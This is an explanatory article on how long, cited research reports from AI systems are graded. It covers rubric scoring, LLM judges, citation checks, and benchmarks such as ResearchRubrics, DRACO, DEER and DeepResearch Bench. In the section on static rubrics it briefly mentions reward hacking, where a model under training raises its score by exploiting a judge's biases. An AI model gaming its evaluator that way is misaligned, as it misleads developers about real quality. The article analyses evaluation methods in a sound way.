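# Evaluating long, cited research answers: the limits of fixed rubrics and of graders without search

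## What a cited research answer is, and why it is hard to grade

A deep research system is a language model that searches for information over many steps and then writes a long answer with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such systems to the public, and several universities and research institutes have released open ones. Researchers have built benchmarks to grade these reports because developers need to know whether a new version writes better reports than the old one, and users need to know how far to trust them. Most of these benchmarks use a second language model to score each report against a list of criteria. This method is difficult because nobody can list in advance everything that makes a research report good, and checking one takes current knowledge that the grading model may not have.

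### From question to report

OpenAI's launch announcement for its own system, *Introducing deep research* (2025), says the system spends 5 to 30 minutes working through hundreds of online sources and returns a report that cites specific sentences or passages. OpenAI also listed weaknesses, including invented facts and trouble telling authoritative information from rumour. The company's user guide, *Deep research* (2025), suggests requests such as a sourced overview of new pay transparency rules in major regions that flags where the law needs interpretation.

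Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the process to three actions: the system can query a search engine for a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets; fetch the full text of a page; or stop. It alternates between searching and fetching until it has a pool of documents, then uses them to write the report. Working systems add stages to this loop. In the system Liu (2026) describes in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, several planning agents explore sources and settle on a plan, research agents draft the sections in parallel while gathering more evidence, and a review of the full draft then directs local revisions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) separates the steps that bring in outside evidence from steps such as planning and synthesis, whose output the system generates itself. Errors can enter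 at either kind of step, and readers can't tell which from the finished report.

Yu and colleagues contrast deep research with deep search, in which an agent looks for one specific fact. Deep search is easy to grade because a program can compare the answer with a stored correct one. Long reports can't be graded this way because they have no reference answers, according to *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Someone could write a reference report in advance and compare others against it. But Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DREAM* that two experts who take on the same question will produce different reports of possibly equal quality, so requiring an exact match with one would fail the other.

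Counting shared words is a looser test than exact matching, but it also fails. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, studied paragraph-length answers to questions from a Reddit forum. At the time, researchers scored these answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with human reference answers. Copying the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two real systems, which scored 16.1 and 18.5. Their own system outscored the longest human answer, 24.4 to 21.2, although human raters preferred the human answer by 68% to 14%.

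### Rubrics and judges

People who know the subject can grade a long answer, but slowly. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), hired experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair of answers, and those answers were far shorter than a research report. Benchmarks therefore use a rubric and an LLM judge. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, usually weighted. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another system's answer, in this case by giving a verdict on each criterion. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tabulates twelve benchmarks for research reports. All twelve use an LLM judge, and all have had some meta-evaluation, a test of the grading method itself against human judgements or known errors.

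A static rubric is one whose authors fix it before they see the answers and do not change it afterwards. In an evolving rubric, criteria come, go or change as new answers and evidence appear. The arithmetic is the same for both. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, give it in this form:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,J(r_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $r_k$ the $k$-th of $K$ criteria and $w_k$ its weight. The judge's verdict $J$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it does not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a verdict of 1 on one of them means the answer has that fault. Only positive weights enter the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1.

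Take OpenAI's request about pay transparency, narrowed to a single country with an invented law, and suppose that the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| States which employers the law now covers | +5 | 1 | +5 |
| Compares the law with rules in two other regions | +3 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Presents a disputed reading of the law as settled | −4 | 1 | −4 |

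The products add up to 2.5 and the positive weights to 8, so the score is 2.5/8, or 0.31. With these weights the lowest possible score is −0.5.

Now suppose the report also mentions that a court suspended part of the law a month ago. An employer would want to know this more than anything else in the report, but no criterion covers it, so the score is 0.31 whether or not the report includes it. Similarly, a fault that nobody anticipated doesn't lower the score. If developers train a model on this score, the training won't reward it for mentioning the ruling or penalize it for the fault.

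The other failure is in the first row. Suppose the law used to cover employers with at least 250 staff, the legislature has since lowered the threshold to 100, and the report gives the old figure. A judge whose training data ended before the change has only the old figure to check against, so it returns a 1, and nothing in its output would show that the verdict is wrong. The correct verdict is 0, which would bring the sum to −2.5 and the score to −0.31, moving the report from the middle of the scale to near the bottom.

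The same judge may also mark down a report that gives the new figure. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this as a closed-world limit: when the needed facts are in neither the supplied text nor the judge's parameters, the judge relies on its priors and can mark down valid work that is new to it.

In closed-book grading, a model writes the criteria or judges the answers from memory, without search or supplied evidence. Search-grounded grading gives the model documents retrieved for the purpose. These may come from the live web or from a frozen corpus, which is a fixed collection that every system searches.

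### Supported claims and true claims

Citations seem to let a grader check claims without relying on its memory, since it can open the cited pages. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined the two measures that most later benchmarks use in some form. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. There is a tradeoff between the two, because adding more citations to every sentence can raise recall but lowers precision if most of them don't support the sentence.

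Citation precision needs a rule for sources that support only part of a sentence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each half. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count towards precision. Hwang and colleagues describe a looser version that counts any citation that fully or partially supports its claim. Precision figures from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

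In 2023 Liu and colleagues had people check answers written by four commercial search engines. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Newer systems still have this problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models, the newest of them from early 2026. For the models from the leading companies, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Letting models search more made this worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the shortfall may come from the method. The program that pairs claims with citations assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences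 before it, so a source that the system meant for one sentence is checked against several.

Onweller and colleagues call this third measure "Fact Check" and its results factual accuracy. The name is misleading because the judge compares the claim only with the cited page. It therefore passes a false claim copied faithfully from an inaccurate page and fails a true claim with the wrong link.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, distinguish whether a source supports a sentence from whether the sentence is true. A sentence s is supported by a source P if an ordinary reader would affirm the statement "According to P, s". In one of their examples, a Wikipedia paragraph states that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released *Wonderwall Music* in November 1968, so the sentence that he was 25 at the time of the release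 passes. If the paragraph had given his birth year as 1933, the false sentence that he was 35 would also have passed. Rashkin and colleagues expressly decline to judge factuality, which they say would also require a separate measure of source quality.

A cited answer has two properties to grade, which Ben Avraham and colleagues call citation faithfulness and factual correctness. A claim is factually correct if it is true, whatever its cited source says. They find that existing benchmarks mostly measure citation faithfulness. In the example above, a report could give the threshold of 250 and link to last year's page from the labour ministry, which supports the claim even though it is false. It could also give the correct threshold of 100 but link to the ministry's home page, which doesn't support it.

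A grader can give separate verdicts on whether a claim is true and whether its citations support it. The grading prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) does this for each claim. The citation verdict may draw only on the sources the report cited for that claim, while the fact verdict may draw on all the evidence the grader has collected. A page that fails to load does not count as contradicting the claim.

Rubric scores do not replace either check. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, split reports into single claims and compared them with the retrieved evidence. Strong systems left out key evidence and attributed claims to the wrong sources while their rubric scores stayed stable. When Wu replaced only the component that writes the report, hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, but overall quality scores stayed largely the same.

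### The argument against static, closed-book rubrics

Shao and colleagues used these difficulties to argue for a training method that builds rubrics from search results and revises them as training goes on. Their argument has two premises.

Long research answers are hard to grade for two reasons. First, what makes an answer good is underspecified. A question about pay transparency, for example, leaves open how much history, comparison or practical advice the reader wants, and an answer can be good or bad in many ways. Second, research questions depend heavily on knowledge, so assessing answers reliably requires access to a large and changing body of facts, beyond what a model's parameters hold. Shao and colleagues conclude that rubrics a model writes from memory can miss critical evidence and subtle errors. They add that such rubrics invite reward hacking, in which a model under training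 raises its score by exploiting the judge's biases instead of writing better answers.

Shao and colleagues state the first premise more strongly in their November 2025 preprint, where they write that a finite set of static rubrics "cannot capture" all the dimensions of quality. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they write only that capturing them fully is hard. The softer wording is better. Any finite list leaves something out, including an evolving rubric, which is also finite at any given moment. The advantage of an evolving rubric is that its writers see some answers before they add the next criterion. Whether a static rubric's omissions do any harm is a separate, empirical question. In a benchmark, they do harm if the missing criteria would have changed which system came out ahead. The danger is greater in training, because the model changes in response to the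 score and may drift towards whatever the rubric leaves out.

Shao and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues and Xu and colleagues for this premise, though both papers predate the current kind of rubric. Krishna and colleagues' result is evidence against grading by word overlap with a reference answer. Xu and colleagues had experts in seven fields compare pairs of answers, and found that the experts often disagreed because they weighted properties such as completeness, factuality and ease of understanding differently. Agreement between experts ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. None of the 12 automatic metrics they tested reliably matched overall human preference.

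This is good evidence that quality is underspecified, but weaker evidence against fixed criteria. Xu and colleagues themselves recommend that graders score separate aspects instead of giving a single overall verdict, and a rubric is one way to do that. Their finding is also a problem for every rubric, static or evolving, because the weights depend on a judgment about what matters most. If two experts disagree about whether completeness matters more than clarity, as experts in computer science did again in the study by Hwang and colleagues, then a weight of +5 reflects the view of only one of them.

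The second premise treats writing the criteria and judging the answer against them as one job, but either can be done with or without search. Mistakes in the two jobs need different remedies. Suppose a model writes the pay transparency rubric closed-book and requires the report to give a threshold of 250 staff. Giving the judge a search engine does not fix this, because a judge that applies the criterion as written will fail a report that gives the right figure. The model needs search when it writes the rubric. With the amended law at hand, it could require a threshold of 100, and then even a closed-book judge could apply the criterion, since it only has to find the number in the report.

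Even good criteria do not guarantee reliable judging, because a long report contains many factual claims and a rubric names only a few of them. To check the others, the judge needs evidence at the time of judging. It also needs evidence for a criterion like the first one in the table, which requires an answer to identify the employers that the law "now" covers but does not list those employers. Ben Avraham and colleagues describe five earlier benchmarks, some with criteria written by people and others with criteria written by models. In all five, a language model without tools applies the criteria for presentation, coverage and analytical depth. Similarly, the training method of Shao and colleagues uses search to help write the rubric, but the judge sees only the final answer.

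Many criteria need no outside knowledge. A judge can tell from the report alone whether it compares the law with rules in two other regions, or whether its sections follow a sensible order. For these criteria, closed-book judging is cheaper, and nothing suggests that it is worse. The second premise applies to criteria that depend on facts, especially facts that change.

Incorrect evidence can mislead a judge. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges catch one kind of error, citing a document that a newer one has replaced. They took 48 such replacements from the official index of internet standards and showed four judges the title, date and abstract of both documents. In some runs, the judges also saw a line from a record of replacements. For half of the cases, the researchers had deleted the entry, so the line listed the old document as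 still in force. On those 24 cases, every judge caught more errors without the record. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 without it and 1 with it. GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the smaller open model Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0.

The judges also caught fewer errors when the line stated only that the record held no replacement, which was true. Warning them that the record was incomplete led all but Gemma to catch most of the errors they had stopped catching, but it also caused false alarms about documents that a newer one had only updated. The test covers one kind of error in one collection, and Shah and colleagues do not claim that LLM judges defer to records in general. But real records often have such gaps, and a judge that searches will encounter them.

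## ResearchRubrics: fixed criteria written by human experts

A static rubric is most likely to work well when people write every criterion and other people check it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *ResearchRubrics*. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Their benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per prompt, and took more than 2,800 hours of human work. No language model drafted or suggested a criterion. In DeepResearch Bench, by contrast, a model writes the criteria and the score is relative to a reference report.

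### Writing and weighting a criterion

Three people work on each task. The first drafts a prompt and its criteria, often starting from a question on a user forum. The second comments and sends the draft back until it is good enough, and the third reviews the result independently and makes final changes. Sharma and colleagues describe all three as experts, meaning people with a strong science or engineering background who are skilled at designing tasks. They need not be specialists in a task's subject, but they work only on subjects they are familiar with.

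The paper illustrates the review with a question about whether social media has done society more good or more harm. In the first draft, one criterion gave 1 point for covering different things like politics. The second version gave 5 points for covering a few key areas. The final version requires at least five domains of society and gives examples, including mental health, politics and the economy, so a judge can count domains instead of guessing what "a few" means.

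Weights run from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, meaning that an answer without them is fundamentally flawed. A weight of −4 or −5 marks an error that makes the answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning. Criteria weighted between −3 and 3 are optional. An answer that misses a mandatory criterion can still make up the lost points with optional ones, because the score is the weighted sum given earlier.

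Sharma and colleagues sort the criteria into six types.

| Type | What it checks | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | Points an informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a treatment | 39.4% |
| Explicit requirements | Points the prompt asks for | 27.7% |
| Synthesis | Whether the answer draws conclusions across sources instead of listing them | 15.8% |
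| Communication | Clarity, organization and tone | 7.8% |
| Instruction following | Constraints in the prompt, such as a topic to leave out | 5.8% |
| References | Whether citations are specific, relevant and support the claims | 3.5% |

The large share of implicit requirements addresses the complaint that research questions don't fully specify what makes an answer good. A subject expert writes down what the question left out, so the criteria go well beyond the wording of the prompt, though they may still be incomplete.

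Each prompt is also labeled on three axes of complexity. Conceptual breadth is the number of distinct topics or sources an answer must combine. Logical nesting is the number of reasoning steps that depend on earlier ones, and 36% of the prompts need four or more. Exploration is how much the prompt leaves open. A request to summarize a given paper's method is low in exploration, while a request for advice on moving to a career with strong future growth is high, because answering it requires first working out what the person cares about.

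### One answer, scored two ways

For the social media question, Sharma and colleagues show three criteria and the verdicts on a sample answer. The answer covers at least five domains, which earns the full 5 points. It mentions no law or regulation, so it earns none of the 3 points available for that. The last criterion, worth −4, penalizes uncited blanket statements about harm to mental health. The answer partly does this and loses 2 points. It scores 3 out of a possible 8, or 0.375.

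That calculation uses three-level grading, with verdicts of satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied. Two-level grading turns every partial verdict into "not satisfied", so the fault no longer lowers the score, the total rises to 5, and the score becomes 0.625. Two-level grading is therefore more lenient whenever a partial verdict concerns a fault. Over the whole benchmark, however, it lowers scores, because most of the weight with partial verdicts is on positive criteria. Google's Gemini Deep Research drops from 67.7% to 61.5%, OpenAI's system from 66.4% to 59.7%, and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%. The order of the three stays the same.

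To find out whether models grade more reliably with two levels or three, the researchers compared the verdicts of nine people on 303 answers with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured agreement with macro F1, where 1 is perfect agreement. For each possible verdict, F1 combines how often the humans agreed when the model gave that verdict with how often the model agreed when the humans gave it. Macro F1 is the average over the verdicts. It was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two levels, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest single score, which Sharma and colleagues place at least 12 points below the best agreement between humans.

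ResearchRubrics concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the systems any better. However, two-level grading scores higher than three-level grading partly because chance agreement is higher with fewer levels. If verdicts were evenly spread, random guessing would score about 0.5 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Two-level grading is still ahead after allowing for this, but by less than in the raw figures.

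A second experiment varied the wording of the criteria, many of which include short examples in brackets. When the researchers had a model remove only these examples, agreement fell by 1 to 4 points. They also had a model expand each criterion into a sentence of about 100 words with more detail and definitions, which lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points. After this expansion, with two grading levels, macro F1 was between 0.51 and 0.56, barely above guessing.

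Sharma and colleagues go too far in taking this as proof that automated expansion cannot replace expert curation. The model had instructions to add any information that might be missing, so the expanded criteria probably demanded more than the originals. If the human verdicts still referred to the originals, as seems likely, the judge and the humans were applying different standards. The experiment is a good reason not to let a model expand a finished criterion, but it is weaker evidence about criteria that a model writes from scratch.

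### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, the best system met under 68% of the weighted criteria, even with partial credit. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to implicit requirements and synthesis. Their chart shows that in an average task, implicit requirements made up 45% to 49% of the failed criteria and synthesis 25% to 29%. These are shares of all failures, although the paper calls them failure rates. Implicit requirements are 39% of all criteria, so systems failed them somewhat more often than their number would predict. Synthesis looks more clearly like a weak point, although its figure is averaged over only the tasks that have synthesis criteria, which pushes it up.

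The effect of complexity is also smaller than the paper suggests. In their preprint, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a "universal performance collapse" on tasks with more than four dependent steps. In the three-level scores, Gemini dropped 5.8 points from shallow to deep nesting, OpenAI's system 4.2 and Perplexity 3.4, and most of that drop came between the shallow and intermediate levels.

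Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words and Perplexity's about 1,800. Within the Gemini and OpenAI reports, longer ones tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.20 to 0.28). A long report has more chances to contain each required point. According to the preprint, the correlation may reflect real information or a bias in the judge, and only an experiment that varies length while holding content constant could distinguish the two.

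Scores have since risen a good deal. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (September 2026) compares four systems. LongCat-DeepResearch scored highest, with 79.83 on all 101 tasks, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro with two-level verdicts. The comparable 2025 score is therefore 61.5, not 67.7. ChatGPT's deep research system scored 74.21, Claude's 72.91 and Gemini's 64.92. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses the same judge and two-level verdicts, so a common convention has formed.

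The gaps between the 2026 systems are less certain than the rise in scores, because Meituan tested its own product, each system's average leaves out missing reports, and the Claude figure comes from an outside source that gave no scores for individual tasks. Implicit requirements are no longer LongCat's main weakness. It scored 79.5 on them, compared with 65.0 on references and 60.0 on communication. Penalties lower these scores, so a category with many negative criteria will look worse.

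### DRACO and DEER

ResearchRubrics relies on generalists and prompts that its makers wrote. Two benchmarks from 2026 keep the fixed expert criteria but change one or both.

*DRACO* (2026) comes from Perplexity, which sells a deep research system and included it in the test. Its 100 tasks started as requests from Perplexity's own users in September and October 2025, chosen from those where the user had reacted badly to an answer. A model removed personal details and made the requests more specific and usually broader. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, then developed the rubrics. One specialist drafted each rubric in 45 to 60 minutes with help from a language model, and a second reviewed it. About 45% of the tasks went back for revision because Perplexity's system scored above 90% on the accepted rubric. The final rubrics contain 3,934 criteria, about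 39 per task, and roughly half of them check facts.

The weights in *DRACO* vary far more than those in ResearchRubrics. Positive weights go up to 20, while a dangerous medical recommendation can subtract 500 points. *DRACO* raises negative totals to zero, so one such recommendation can reduce an answer's score to zero even if the rest of the answer is good.

Perplexity's system came first. The choice of tasks does not obviously explain this, because the unhappy users and the 90% rule both selected for tasks it did badly on. The comparison was also uneven because Perplexity's system ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, while the OpenAI systems dated from June 2025. *DRACO* also reports the scores under three different judges. The two Claude entries in the table are ordinary models with search and code tools.

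| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Opus 4.6) | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity (Opus 4.5) | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 |

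*DRACO* describes the ranking as stable across judges, but this is true only of the first four places. Below them, OpenAI's o3 system beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points under one judge and loses by 9 under another. The scores themselves vary much more. The same Perplexity reports, graded against the same criteria, score 50 or 75 depending on the judge.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 101 criteria for all 50 of its tasks. The team, mainly from LG AI Research, derived them from 80 published standards for reports in 20 fields. Because the criteria don't change, a low score on one of them means the same thing in a chemistry report as in a history report, and developers can see where a system is weak in general.

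A universal list can't contain the facts of any one subject, so each task also has what Han and colleagues call expert evaluation guidance. A specialist lists what an adequate answer must contain, in statements the judge can check against the report, and a second specialist from the same field reviews the list. This guidance serves much the same purpose as the prompt-specific criteria in ResearchRubrics.

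The third component checks claims throughout the report, including those without their own citations. For each sentence, a model finds the earlier sentences it depends on. The checker then tests the sentence against its own citations, if any, and those of the earlier sentences.

In one example, a report cites a source for solar cells that reached 45% efficiency in the laboratory. The next sentence attributes the gain to layers of different semiconductors but has no citation, so the checker tests it against the previous sentence's source. The report later states that the panels can withstand a category 4 hurricane. Because this claim doesn't depend on any cited sentence, the checker labels it unsourced and doesn't look for evidence. The method covers much more of a report than a check of marked citations does, but it still measures support by the report's own sources, so it doesn't establish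 whether the hurricane claim is true.

### What fixed expert criteria offer

Han and colleagues favor a fixed list of criteria over ones that a model generates for each task. They doubt that generated criteria capture what matters most in an expert report, and they argue that scores are hard to interpret or compare when the criteria vary. Sharma and colleagues argue that grading is partly circular when one model writes the criteria and another applies them, and that people who only review a model's draft may anchor on it. A rubric that people wrote from the start avoids both problems. It is also readable, so a developer who disputes a score can look up the criterion on which the report lost points. *DRACO*, whose specialists used a model, accepts some risk of anchoring in exchange for speed.

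Comparability is the best supported of these merits. Anyone can run a new system on the same 2,593 criteria, so we can say that scores rose by 18 points in a year. Repeatability depends on using the same judge as well as the same rubric. In *DRACO*, five grading runs with the same judge differed by only a few tenths of a point, while changing the judge moved scores by up to 27 points.

The main expense is labour. ResearchRubrics took 2,800 hours to build, which is about 28 hours per prompt, or a little over an hour per criterion. Perplexity can generate new tasks automatically from its traffic, but *DRACO* acknowledges that the rubrics still need human work, so the benchmark stays static. Running the tests also costs money. EvalScope's *ResearchRubrics*, a guide to running the benchmark with the EvalScope toolkit, warns that one full run needs 2,593 separate judgments.

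### When the facts change

Many criteria will not go out of date. For example, one prompt in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues published on Hugging Face asks for a history of Mount Gretna, Pennsylvania. Its first criterion is that the report identifies Robert Habersham Coleman as the man behind the town's founding. The judge only has to find his name in the report.

Other criteria depend on a date. Five of the 101 prompts concern current events and eleven are consumer research, where prices and products change. EvalScope reproduces a prompt asking for a plan for 4 July 2025 in Washington. One criterion deducts 4 points for events from other years, such as a parade route from 2023. The criterion stays correct because the prompt names the day. But a system tested in late 2026 would have to reconstruct the day's events from pages that are still online, and EvalScope warns that results on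 such tasks depend on when the test is run.

This criterion is harder for the judge to apply. If a report presents the 2023 parade route as the route for 2025, nothing in the text reveals the error. The judge's instructions, printed in full in Sharma and colleagues' preprint, tell it to rely only on the document's contents, and it has no search tool or sources. It can catch the error only if it has memorized the old route.

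Criteria with examples raise a similar difficulty. The social media rubric rewards discussion of regulation and lists several American laws as examples. According to the instructions, such lists are correct but incomplete, and the judge should "make your own final judgment about what qualifies as correct". If a report discusses a law from 2026, the judge has to decide from memory whether the law exists and does what the report describes. Keeping the usual judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, makes scores comparable from year to year, but its knowledge falls further behind the reports it grades. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested graders for this weakness using deliberately outdated reports.

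Rubric writers can avoid part of the problem by including the answer in the criterion, as with the pay transparency threshold of 100. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for everyday research tasks, requires this. In its example, the criterion requires the answer to state that a fictional subscription costs 20 dollars a month as of 30 June 2026. Rubric writers must supply the verified price instead of asking the judge to find it online. Unless the question asks for the price on 30 June, the criterion becomes outdated if the price rises in July, and a report with the correct new price fails.

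No such fix exists for criteria about references, because nobody can know in advance which pages a report will cite. Sharma and colleagues want these criteria to check whether citations support the claims, but a judge that sees only the report can't open the links. It can only tell whether a citation is there and looks plausible. The judge's verdicts differed from the humans' on a larger share of the reference criteria than of most other types.

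## DeepResearch Bench: criteria written by a model, scores set against a reference report

ResearchRubrics took about 28 hours of human work per prompt. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave most of that work to a language model. People still write the questions, but a model writes the criteria, grades the reports and checks their citations. Judging report quality cost an average of 13 cents per query. The team, from the University of Science and Technology of China and the Beijing company MetastoneTechnology, also changed the scoring so that each report's score depends on how it compares with a reference report on the same question.

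### The 100 tasks

Du and colleagues wanted the mix of subjects to match what people ask for, so they started with 96,147 anonymized queries to a chatbot with web search. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, picked out the 44,019 that it judged to need several rounds of searching, some analysis and a written report, and sorted them into 22 fields. That is 46% of the queries, which seems high for ordinary chatbot traffic, so the filter was probably loose. The team then divided the 100 tasks among the fields in proportion to the number of queries in each. Half of the tasks are in Chinese and half in English. Science and technology, and business and finance, have the largest shares, according to the *DeepResearch Bench* website.

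The original 96,147 queries determined only how many tasks each field got. People with doctorates and senior practitioners with more than five years' experience wrote the tasks, and the team screened them for clarity and difficulty. *DRACO*'s tasks, by contrast, began as real requests. The DeepResearch Bench tasks are meant to test the upper limits of the systems, so they are probably harder than the typical query in the original set.

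### How RACE scores a report

RACE stands for Reference-based and Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation with Dynamic Weighting. It always uses the same four dimensions, because models that wrote criteria from scratch tended to stray from what the team wanted to measure. Comprehensiveness is whether the report includes everything important, insight is the depth of its analysis, instruction following is how closely it answers the question, and readability covers its structure and language.

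The judge model first reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 among the four dimensions. It does this several times, and RACE averages the results. The prompt, which Du and colleagues print in their appendix, includes a sample task about whether to invest in electric car charging in suburban areas. In that example, insight gets the largest weight, 0.35, because the report's value lies in its recommendation.

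The model then writes criteria within each dimension, with weights that again add up to 1. Another sample task is about how remote work affects commercial property in large American cities. One comprehensiveness criterion, weighted 0.20, is whether the article covers offices, shops and industrial buildings, including vacancy rates and rents. Another, weighted 0.15, is whether it examines how the effects differ between cities.

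Finally, the judge reads the target report and the reference report together and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. In symbols:

$$A(R)=\sum_{d} W_d \sum_{k} w_{d,k}\,s_{d,k}(R) \qquad\qquad \text{score}=100\times\frac{A(\text{target})}{A(\text{target})+A(\text{reference})}$$

Here $W_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$, $w_{d,k}$ is the weight of its $k$-th criterion, and $s_{d,k}(R)$ is the mark that report $R$ receives on that criterion. The first formula gives each report a weighted average out of 10, and the second turns the two averages into a final score. The example below uses the weights from the car charging task and invented marks, already averaged within each dimension.

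| Dimension | Weight | Target report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Weighted average | | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The final score is 7.2/(7.2 + 8.0), or 47.4 on a scale of 100. Two reports with equal averages would each score 50, however good or bad they were.

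Du and colleagues contrast their adaptive criteria with static rubrics, by which they seem to mean lists that stay the same for every task. RACE's criteria differ from task to task, but each task's criteria stay fixed when new answers or new evidence appear. The model writes them from the task alone, before it sees any report, and the project stores them in its code repository.

The model also has no search tool when it writes the criteria. In the remote work example, the criterion asks for vacancy rates but doesn't state any, so it won't go out of date when the rates change. But a report with the wrong rates can get full marks unless the judge recalls the right ones. A specialist could have written the correct figure into the criterion. The team's successor benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench II*, takes its criteria from expert-written articles instead.

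The judge can't use the report's sources to catch the error either, because a model removes all citations and reference lists before scoring. This step is meant to keep long or complicated citation formats from distorting the scores, but it also means that RACE treats a well-sourced claim the same as an unsourced one.

### What the reference report does to the score

Du and colleagues first tried scoring reports one at a time, but the judge tended to give all of them high marks, which hid real differences in quality. Giving the judge a reference report for comparison seems to help, since RACE agreed less often with people about which of two reports was better when the reference was removed. The judge is also somewhat sensitive to order, since swapping the positions of the two reports in the prompt lowered agreement by about 2 points.

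The ratio itself compresses differences between systems. This is what happens to a report's score if the reference averages 8.0:

| Target's average mark | Final score |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42.9 |
| 7.0 | 46.7 |
| 8.0 | 50.0 |
| 9.0 | 52.9 |
| 10.0 | 55.6 |

One extra mark out of 10 adds only about 3 points out of 100 to a report's score, and each further mark adds less. A perfect report would score 55.6.

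Du and colleagues acknowledge that the scores look close together and advise readers to focus on rankings and proportional differences. They liken RACE scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100. This understates the difference, because a report that scores 45 earned 45 marks for every 55 the reference earned, which is 82% as many, not 90%. Dividing a score by its distance from 100 recovers this ratio.

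The ratio also cancels out much of the effect of a judge's strictness, an advantage that Du and colleagues don't emphasize. If a stricter judge lowered both averages in the example by a fifth, to 5.76 and 6.4, the score would still be 47.4. In *DRACO*, which scores each report on its own, changing the judge moved some scores by more than 20 points.

### How FACT checks citations

FACT, the Framework for Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness, checks whether cited sources support the report's statements, which RACE does not do. A smaller model, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each cited statement and its source's URL. If several statements with the same URL give the same fact, FACT keeps only one. A web service then fetches the page's text, and the model judges whether it supports the statement.

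FACT computes two figures from these verdicts. Citation accuracy, a form of citation precision, is the share of statement and source pairs that pass, calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks. Effective citations is the average number of passing pairs per task. If a system produces 40 pairs on one task, of which 30 pass, and no citations on a second task, its accuracies on the two tasks are 75% and 0%, so its citation accuracy is 37.5%. It averages 15 effective citations.

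The model seems good enough at judging whether a page supports a statement. On a random sample of 100 statement-page pairs, its judgments matched people's on 96% of the pairs they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. However, the sample is small, and it tests only whether the model can compare a statement with a page.

More importantly, the two figures don't establish whether a source is authoritative or a claim is true, as the Meituan LongCat Team notes. They also exclude claims without citations, so FACT has no equivalent of citation recall. A report could make ten claims, cite a supporting source for only the safest one, and score 100% for citation accuracy.

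The effective citations metric has the opposite weakness, because it rewards a larger number of citations. Longer reports have room for more of them, so the Meituan team recommends stating a report's length alongside the count. FACT also removes duplicates only when they cite the same source, so a report that supports one fact with three different pages can earn three effective citations.

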